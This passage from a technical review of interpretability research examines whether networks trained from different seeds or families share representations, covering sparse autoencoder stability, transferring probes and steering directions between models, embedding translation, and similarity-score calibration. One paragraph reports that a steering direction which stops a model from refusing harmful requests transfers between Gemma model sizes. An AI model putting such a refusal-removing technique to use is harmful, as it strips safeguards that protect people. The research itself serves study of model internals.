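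They also found regularities across seeds that don't depend on pairing up neurons. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, from about halfway through the model, more and more neurons raise the probability of some related group of tokens, such as years. Close to the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a group become much more common. The seeds seem to have similar numbers of neurons with each function at each depth, even though few of the neurons match individually.

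A network also often has several neurons for the same feature. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. They suspect that such neurons agree on a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or that each makes its own errors and the network in effect averages them. If the neurons do differ on rarer features, a readout moved from a universal neuron in one network to its counterpart in another could work on common inputs but fail on unusual ones.

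### Two dictionaries for one network

Researchers use SAEs, the learned dictionaries that Bangachev and colleagues applied, to undo this kind of mixing. An SAE approximates a representation $h$ as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the direction of entry $i$ in the dictionary, $z_i$ is how active the entry is, $b$ is a constant, and only a few of the $z_i$ are above zero for any one token. Many researchers hoped that these entries would be the network's true features. If so, any two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones.

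Experiments that train two SAEs on one network, changing only the SAE's seed, are easy to confuse with experiments that train SAEs on different networks. The first kind measures how much disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves, and only the second can reveal a difference between networks. Two dictionaries for one network have directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them using the cosine of the angle between directions. For two networks, that cosine is meaningless without a map between their spaces, so researchers usually compare which inputs activate each entry.

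Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the entries of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the directions $e_i$ and once using the weights that determine when each entry is active. They counted an entry as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the entries were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unshared entries had clear interpretations, so any one dictionary probably misses some meaningful features.

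On Llama 3 8B, a much larger network, only 30% of the entries were shared. But the dictionaries for Llama had about 131,000 entries, four times as many, and on Pythia-160M the overlap fell as dictionaries grew. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that larger networks are less consistent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the dictionary entries that fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other SAEs had a close match for each entry. They called an entry stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

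The unstable entries were less important on the whole. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting randomly chosen stable entries with deleting four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for their lower activity. Deleting the stable entries still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

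Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions of unstable entries concentrate in a region of the layer's space that is nearly the same for every SAE. To see how this could happen, they generated 32-dimensional artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane, but many sets of directions within it describe the data about equally well, and each seed led to a different set. In GPT-2 the region is far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width. The agreement is less impressive there than in the artificial data, because two unrelated regions of that size would overlap substantially by chance.

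The type of SAE also matters. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for 16,384-entry dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active entries for each token, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and the L1 penalty discourages a large total activation.

| Type of SAE | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
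|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The last two rows show the same share of variance explained, but TopK has three times as many unstable entries. Every row uses the same network, so the network can't have caused the difference.

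Important entries may also fail to recur. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked entries by how much deleting each one harmed the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They attribute this to massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few units on a few tokens. These values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce that direction with one entry, or with several entries whose other components cancel out, and each seed leads to a different combination.

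Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 entries with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share stayed at 44–68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important entries fail to recur, but they don't explain why so many ordinary entries also fail to recur.

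These results seem to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable entries account for most of a dictionary's performance. But the entries that split the dominant direction among them make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and over all entries Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalised the activations before training, which may have reduced the problem in their SAEs.

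The explanation based on interchangeable directions suggests that entries should be least stable where many directions lie close together. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, expected this too, but found the opposite. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and measured how close each entry's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Entries with closer neighbours were more likely to recur. Given one stable and one unstable entry, the stable one had closer neighbours about 82% of the time. The matches looked genuine, since matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that interchangeable directions can cause instability, so this result doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that many entries fail to recur for some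 other reason.

In the same study, the share of entries that recurred in all three SAEs was 64% with 64 active entries per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256, where most entries had almost stopped responding to anything. The amount of training data can have a similarly large effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Strict matches rose from 2% of entries after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Short training probably also explains much of the low figure in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which trained SAEs on 1.5 million tokens and found matches between seeds for only 1.1% to 3.9% of entries.

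This disagreement arises within a single network, so it sets a baseline for comparisons between networks. If two dictionaries for one network share 42% of their entries, the same overlap between dictionaries for two different networks would not be evidence that the networks differ. The disagreement is also a problem for any detector that reads an SAE entry, because anyone who retrains the SAE has to find the corresponding entry again, and it may no longer exist, even though the network hasn't changed.

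### One dictionary for several networks

If training dictionaries separately creates some of the mismatch, training one dictionary on several networks should remove that part. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The models share the same dictionary entries, but each has its own encoder, which converts its representations into entry activations, and its own decoder, which converts those activations back.

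For each piece of text, the training procedure picks one set of active entries for all the models. Half the time it adds up the four models' activations, rescaled so that none dominates, and keeps the entries with the highest totals. The rest of the time it picks the entries using one model chosen at random, so that each encoder also learns to work without the others. Training also penalises errors when one model's decoder reconstructs that model's representation from another model's activations.

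Ognev and colleagues then measured how strongly each entry's activations correlated between models on the same text. The correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separate SAEs whose entries they matched afterwards. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as dedicated SAEs did.

The researchers acknowledge that some of that agreement exists because they trained for it, but training could not have produced all of it if the models had nothing in common. On text outside the training data, one model's entry activations could reconstruct, on average, about 75% of the variance in another model's representation. Descriptions of what the entries respond to also carried over between models, though the researchers had not trained for this. The result is a good reason not to treat unmatched SAE entries as proof that the models' content is unmatched.

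Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary does not measure differences between seeds, because the four models also differ in architecture and training data. A clean test would fit one shared dictionary to several seeds of the same network. The dictionary does not provide a fixed readout either. A detector that reads a shared entry depends on an encoder fitted to each model, so it is a translated readout. Ognev and colleagues can add a new model without changing the dictionary, but they still have to train an encoder and decoder for it.

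### What networks from different seeds predict

Comparing predictions avoids the problem of finding counterparts between separately trained networks. Every copy of a language model assigns probabilities to the same list of tokens, and engineers number the output units before training, so the unit for a given token has the same number in each copy. The output layer is therefore one place where the copies share coordinates.

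Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two seeds give token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ in some context, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence between two seeds' predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. If one seed gives two possible next words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.19. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. They used five seeds at each of five network sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Agreement between seeds went through four phases.

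| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the networks predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Tokens that depend on the context |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, if the network is large enough | Tokens that depend increasingly on longer contexts |

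The networks' predictions of real text improved throughout, even while networks trained from different seeds were becoming less alike. All of them got closer to the true distribution, but they made different errors as they did.

In the last phase, larger networks came back together faster, while the smallest barely did so and ended about as far apart as they had started. This is direct evidence that larger networks agree more across seeds, at least in what they predict. However, networks trained from different seeds converged on common words and on function words such as "the", but stayed further apart on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they agreed less after training than before it, though untrained networks agree only in giving every token nearly the same probability. The weaker agreement on rare words fits the finding by Bangachev and colleagues that different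 models' representations agree less on rarer words.

The networks came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The team trained nine new seeds at each of the five sizes, making ten per size with the original models. They varied the starting weights and the order of the data. They measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. Networks with similar overall accuracy still often gave different answers to the same question.

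Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The probes performed similarly for every seed, and the researchers concluded that the representations remain similar. But they fitted a new probe to each network, so the result doesn't show that the information is in the same place in each one. They measured angles between probes only for successive checkpoints of the same training run.

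Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers whose training loss had suddenly spiked. One of them, seed 3, is among the five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used at that size. Including it should, if anything, have made the largest networks look less alike, so it probably doesn't explain the trend with size.

Van der Wal and colleagues describe collections of networks trained from different seeds. Among the collections that cover more than one size, theirs has the largest networks, with up to 410 million parameters. Llama 3 8B is about 20 times larger, and Paulo and Belrose could vary only the SAE's seed on it, not the network's. The largest networks in any of the collections are ten versions of Llama-2-7B, which Madaan and colleagues trained from different seeds in 2024 on 210 billion tokens. That collection covers only one size, and Madaan and colleagues had not released it when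 van der Wal and colleagues published theirs.

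## The view that a translated readout is enough

A network can lack counterparts for most of another network's neurons and still hold the same information, as the rotated toy network did. Some researchers therefore see no need for shared coordinates. In their view, a simple map connects the two networks, and an engineer can fit that map to transfer a probe from one to the other. Fitting the map requires activations from both networks but no examples labelled with the concept, so one map could transfer many probes.

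### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, gave this view a precise form. Their hypothesis concerns models that learn from the same data and use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It holds that the representations of such models "can be linearly mapped from one to the other". More exactly, for a source model $S$ and a target model $T$, there should be a layer in each, a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$ such that

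$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + b$$

for every input $x$ from the range of text that the training data covers. The hypothesis leaves open how close the approximation has to be. It sets no condition on size, so it should also hold between a small model and a large one.

The argument for translating a readout assumes a single high-dimensional space with a direction for every feature that can be learned from the data. An input has a position $u$ in that space, and each model stores a compressed copy of $u$. If two models activate the same features with the same strength, a map from one (the source) to the other (the target) can undo the source's compression and then apply the target's. This works only if the source kept everything that the target kept. A small model has fewer dimensions and has probably dropped some features that a large one retains. The argument therefore supports translating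 a readout for a feature that both models have, but it does not establish that a large model's whole representation can be derived from a small one's.

Bello and colleagues looked for the common space in published SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two sizes of a Google language model. They fitted a linear map from the larger model's 16,384 dictionary directions to the smaller model's and found a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If every direction in the smaller model's dictionary has length 1, which is the usual convention, then fitting it from an unrelated matrix with 3,584 columns would leave an error of about

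$$\sqrt{16384}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{3584}{16384}} \approx 113$$

The fit also paired SAE entries by number, although separately trained SAEs number their entries arbitrarily. Better evidence comes from moving a readout or a direction to another model and checking whether it still works.

### How a probe moves, and how a direction moves

Engineers use directions in activation space for steering as well as probing. To steer a network, they add a vector to its activations to change what it does, for example to make a language model answer in French. Steering directions and probing directions need different rules for translation between networks.

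Let $x$ be the old network's representation of an input and $y$ the new network's. Fit a map from the new network to the old one, $x \approx My + c$. The old probe's score is then

$$w\cdot x \approx w\cdot(My + c) = (M^\top w)\cdot y + w\cdot c$$

The translated probe therefore has weights $M^\top w$, and the constant $w\cdot c$ shifts its threshold. Using it is equivalent to mapping each of the new network's activations into the old network's activation space and running the old probe on the result.

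A steering direction $v$ has to travel the other way, because the engineer wants the change in $y$ that corresponds to adding $v$ to $x$. Fit the opposite map, $y \approx Nx + d$. Then

$$N(x+v) + d = (Nx + d) + Nv$$

The offset cancels, and the direction to add in the new network is $Nv$.

When the two maps undo each other exactly, $N = M^{-1}$. The two rules then give the same vector whenever $M^\top = M^{-1}$, that is, when $M$ is a rotation. For any other map they can differ. The first two units of the toy network show this, with the dog at (2, 1) and the cat at (2, −1). The vector (1, 2) can serve either as a dog probe or as a direction that pushes activations towards "dog".

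| New network | Probe (1, 2) becomes | Steering direction (1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated: $y_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, $y_2 = -0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ | (2.2, 0.4) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Stretched: $y_1 = 2x_1$, $y_2 = x_2$ | (0.5, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the stretched network, the dog is at (4, 1) and the cat is at (4, −1). The correct probe, (0.5, 2), still gives them scores of 4 and 0. Moving the probe by the steering rule would instead give (2, 2), with scores of 10 and 6. Both are above the old threshold of 1, so the probe would classify the cat as a dog.

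A map between networks of different widths has no exact inverse, so an engineer has to fit both $M$ and $N$ instead of computing one from the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained the two maps together, with a penalty that pushed each to undo the other.

### First experiments within one family

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families, using ordinary web text. Once the activations were stored, fitting a map for the Pythia pair took about 1% of the computation needed to train one sparse autoencoder.

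They first tested how much the maps preserve by running the early layers of one model, mapping the result, and feeding it through the later layers of the other model to get a prediction. The table gives the average prediction loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
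| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five combinations do worse than either of their models alone, so the maps lose information that the models use.

A probe can work even when translation preserves much less of the representation. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight binary classification datasets, then applied them to Pythia-160M's activations after mapping those activations into Pythia-70M's space. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M.

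They also carried over probes that read only 1 to 50 SAE entries. On most datasets these did clearly better than probes that read random entries, but they were weak on the datasets about programming code and about language. The same two kinds of dataset also caused problems with GPT-2. Refitting the weights on the same entries restored the accuracy. Evidently the map had preserved the information, but the old weights no longer combined it correctly. Refitting, however, requires labelled examples from the new network, which translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

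Some kinds of feature also transfer more reliably than others. In the GPT-2 pair, SAE entries that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while entries that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A high average across probes is therefore weak evidence that a particular probe will work.

### Steering a large model from a small one

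To test steering, Chen and colleagues computed directions that switch a model's answers from English to another language. They tried 20 languages on 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, as the share of answers in the target language.

| Target language | Direction found in the 9B model | Direction carried from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
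| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Over all 20 languages, the carried directions worked 22% of the time on average, and the model's own directions 32%. But six carried directions worked more than half the time, and eleven worked at most 1% of the time. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the carried direction worked much more often than the model's own. Those four cases are stronger evidence that the large model's own directions were poor than that the translation was good.

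Languages that are more common in web text carried over better. Chen and colleagues had fitted the map on web text, which may have contained too little Czech. If so, more varied text would fix the problem. Their experiment can't show whether the problem lies in the choice of text or in the two models.

Bello and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the same two sizes of Gemma to test a steering direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The direction had about the same effect whether they found it in the model itself or carried it over from the other one. They judged this on 15 responses at each steering strength. Carried and native steering were also highly correlated on most of a set of multiple-choice tasks. However, their formula adds the map's constant offset to the carried direction, although the offset should cancel, so the direction they tested may have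 contained a component unrelated to refusal. They leave open how large the difference in size can be before the method stops working, for instance whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

### Maps between families

The transferability hypothesis covers only models with the same tokenizer and training data, but later experiments went further. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes and steering directions among three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 texts unrelated to the concepts.

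They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and each model's best probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached 0.96 to 0.98. Recovery is the share of the effect of a network's own readout that a translated one reproduces. Translated probes recovered 81–91% of the score above 0.5, and translated steering directions recovered 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. Recovery was higher for the probe than for the steering direction in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because AUROC leaves little room for differences near its maximum of 1. On a scale without a maximum, the probes recovered 65–79% and still did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

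If each pair of models needs its own map, the number of maps grows with the square of the number of models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) avoid this in *One Adapter Pair per Model* by connecting every model to one shared space with 3,072 dimensions. Each model gets a pair of linear adapters, one that converts its activations into the shared space and one that converts them back. Two small nonlinear modules, the same for all models, sit between the adapters and the space. Kim and colleagues trained the whole system on four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and then froze it. They then added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its adapters, on unlabelled text that the other models had also processed.

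Kim and colleagues trained one probe in the shared space for each of nine categories, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, using activations from the first four models. These probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on those models, compared with 0.963 for probes trained on each model separately. The same probes, with no change to weights or thresholds, averaged 0.959 on OLMo. The bias probe was the weakest there, at 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on each of the first four models. They don't give scores for probes trained on OLMo itself, so it is unknown how much of that performance the shared probes recover.

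This is still a translated readout, like a detector that reads the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, but fitting the adapter took little data. With activations from 10,000 matching points in the text, the adapter picked out the shared-space vector from the same text 99.6% of the time, and using ten times as many points brought no real improvement. Ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, also joined the shared space successfully, all from the same four families as the original models (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon).

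But Kim and colleagues had screened the models beforehand. They fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and a Llama model, then checked how often the map matched activations from the same text. Four candidates scored above 98% and five scored below 5%. The rejected models include Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, which are well known and not unusually small. The good results therefore apply to models that had already passed a test of linear similarity.

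A probe may still transfer between models that fail that test, because a map must preserve much more to pick one text out of 4,096 than to preserve a single direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested a larger model from the same Gemma 3 series, and probes moved into and out of it with at least 81% recovery.

### Translation without matching examples

All these methods need both networks to process the same inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement for text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They propose a Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data become so alike that someone can learn to translate between them without knowing which vectors come from the same input.

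Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each of two models, computed on different passages. It trains a translator against a second network that learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. This alone could produce realistic vectors that represent the wrong passages, so the training also requires that a vector translated there and back return to its starting point, and that translation preserve how similar the passages are to one another. When they left out either requirement, the translator's matches were at or near chance.

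To test a translator, they checked whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's embedding of the same passage than to its embeddings of 8,191 other passages. Between models built on different base networks, this held for 82–100% of passages. Among the three models built on BERT, the original vectors matched correctly at least 99% of the time without translation. Their coordinates therefore agree to a useful degree, probably because these models began from the same or similar pretrained weights, unlike two networks trained from scratch with different seeds.

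The method still has several requirements:

- It needs many embeddings from the new model. With 50,000 from one of the two models, 81% of translations found the right partner, and with 10,000 only 1% did.
- The texts have to be of the same general kind. Both sets must be text in the same language, and translators trained on questions and Wikipedia passages were much less reliable on medical records. The worst pair there found the right record 1% of the time, although the translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.82 with the correct ones.
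- The models need similar objectives. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time.
- Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

Dar (2025) presents a simpler method, *mini-vec2vec*, which groups each model's embeddings into clusters and pairs the clusters by how similar they are to one another. It then fits a rotation to the pairs and refines it. The method works about as well as vec2vec or better, and it runs on an ordinary processor with 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million. A nearly pure rotation is enough, which fits the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues that contrastive learners end up with the same inner products. But embedding models typically train on a contrastive objective, so translating between them is weaker evidence that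 the same would work for the inner layers of a language model.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each input by its cosine similarities to an agreed set of reference inputs. This avoids fitting a map, but every network has to process the reference inputs.

### Where the three views part

The researchers who expect convergence, those who find lasting differences between seeds, and those who rely on translation disagree on four points:

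- Whether the scaling trend is real. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models are more alike, but scores such as mKNN and CKA can rise for reasons unrelated to shared content.
- Whether the trend reaches coordinates. A fixed readout needs it to, but a translated one doesn't.
- What translation costs. The maps above were cheap to fit, but some models failed the screening and some concepts didn't survive the move. Larger tests have found further failures.
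- Whether a translated readout can serve as a reward, a score that training changes the network to increase. In all the experiments above, the networks' weights stayed fixed while the researchers read or steered them.

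## Whether the measured convergence survives correction

In 2026, several research groups reanalysed Huh and colleagues' comparison of language models and vision models and reached conflicting conclusions. Most of their tests compare models trained on different kinds of data, which is a much harder case than comparing two copies of one network trained from different random seeds. Two language models may still be alike even where a language model and a vision model are not.

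### How width and depth raise a score by chance

CKA is higher for wider layers even when two networks have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). To see why, suppose that every activation in both networks is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, for $n$ inputs and layers of $d$ units. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is then a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. It averages zero, but its square averages $n$, and there are $d^2$ entries. In $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$, the $d$ diagonal entries are each close to $n$, and the remaining entries are noise whose squares again average $n$. The formula for CKA then gives

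$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{n d^2}{d n^2 + d^2 n} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

Two layers of unrelated random vectors have a CKA score of about $d/n$ when their width $d$ is much smaller than the number of inputs $n$. The score approaches 1 in very wide layers because random vectors there are almost perpendicular. Both tables of inner products are then large on the diagonal and small elsewhere, and this shared pattern makes the score high.

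The chance level of mKNN, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on the width. The table compares the two scores for pure noise with 1,024 inputs, the number that Huh and colleagues used.

| Units per layer | CKA by chance | mKNN by chance ($k=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The models in the original comparison cover about this range of widths. Real layers vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance levels are lower than these but can still rise as models get wider.

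Depth adds to the problem because Huh and colleagues kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs, and a 40-layer and an 80-layer model give 3,200. If chance scores followed a bell curve around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the pairs were independent, the highest would be about 0.157 among 288 pairs and 0.171 among 3,200. Gröger and colleagues prove that this inflation grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The resemblance between neighbouring layers reduces the inflation further. Depth alone therefore has a small effect. It matters more when combined with width, because searching many layers makes it more likely that one of them has a high chance level.

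This objection doesn't apply to every earlier result. Morcos and colleagues compared the same number of channels at every width, so an increase in the number of units compared can't have produced their trend across seeds. Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers, so chance may have contributed to the high CKA of their widest networks.

### Calibration by re-pairing

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is next to a caption for some other picture, and compute the score again. Each model's representations stay exactly as they were, so whatever similarity remains must come from width, depth and the number of inputs. They repeat the shuffle, 200 times in their controlled tests, and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

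$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, an mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14, and a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When the reported score is the maximum over many pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again, so the threshold also corrects for selecting the highest-scoring pair.

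They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking before and after calibration.

| Score | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All inner products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | All positions, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
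| mKNN | Which inputs are nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on their overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so even the distances between close neighbours did not match across models. When the researchers replaced the vision models with video models, calibrated mKNN rose with the size of the language model only if the video model was large.

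The neighbour score that Huh and colleagues relied on still shows convergence after the correction, so the result does less damage to their argument than it might seem to. But calibrated neighbour overlap supports a weaker claim than theirs, because two models can share neighbours and still have different geometries.

### Whether calibration removes too much

The loss of the CKA trend may itself come from how Gröger and colleagues calibrated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October to this study and two others, trace the problem to the maximum over layers. They start from an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling:

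$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. A layer that varies equally along 50 directions and not at all along any others has an effective dimension of 50, however many units it has. Different layers of one model can therefore have very different chance levels. When the calibration repeats the search over layers, its threshold is near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if the highest real score came from a different pair.

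A made-up example shows how this can reverse a trend. For simplicity, each layer's threshold equals its chance level, and the vision model has only one layer.

| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: score, chance level | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10 |
| Last layer: score, chance level | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.45 |
| Middle layer, calibrated | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Last layer, calibrated | 0.19 | 0.24 |
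| Maximum, calibrated | 0.38 | 0.27 |

After calibration, the larger model is more similar to the vision model than the smaller model is at every layer. Yet the calibrated maximum is lower for the larger model, because its score of 0.60 comes from its middle layer while its threshold of 0.45 comes from its last layer.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For each of 17 vision models, they measured the rank correlation between CKA and language model size within each of four families, then averaged over the vision models.

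| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The thresholds followed the highest chance level in all four families. Calibration erased or reversed the trend where that level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and left it almost intact in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in every family. A version of CKA that corrects each pair of layers separately, which keeps its chance level at zero, also kept its trend.

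This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. Shi and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA-1's trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88, so the choice of layers evidently matters for more than one reason. The evidence from the same models can favor or oppose global convergence depending on the procedure, so it only weakly supports any claim about growth.

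### Millions of pictures instead of a thousand

Neighbour overlap survives calibration, but among only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may still be far from it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement holds when closer neighbours are available. They kept the original 1,024 picture-caption pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection from which neighbours are drawn. One gallery had a million items from Wikipedia and another had 15 million from the web.

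In the larger galleries, both models find closer matches, but often different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's closest match may be a car at the same angle, while the language model's closest match for the caption may describe the same make of car photographed from another side. Both matches are reasonable, but mKNN counts them as a disagreement.

For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap fell steeply:

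| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With ten neighbours and 15 million items, the two models share roughly one neighbour per 12 queries. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues accept that the overlap is far above chance but argue that models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. They add that most of the remaining matches in the largest galleries are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

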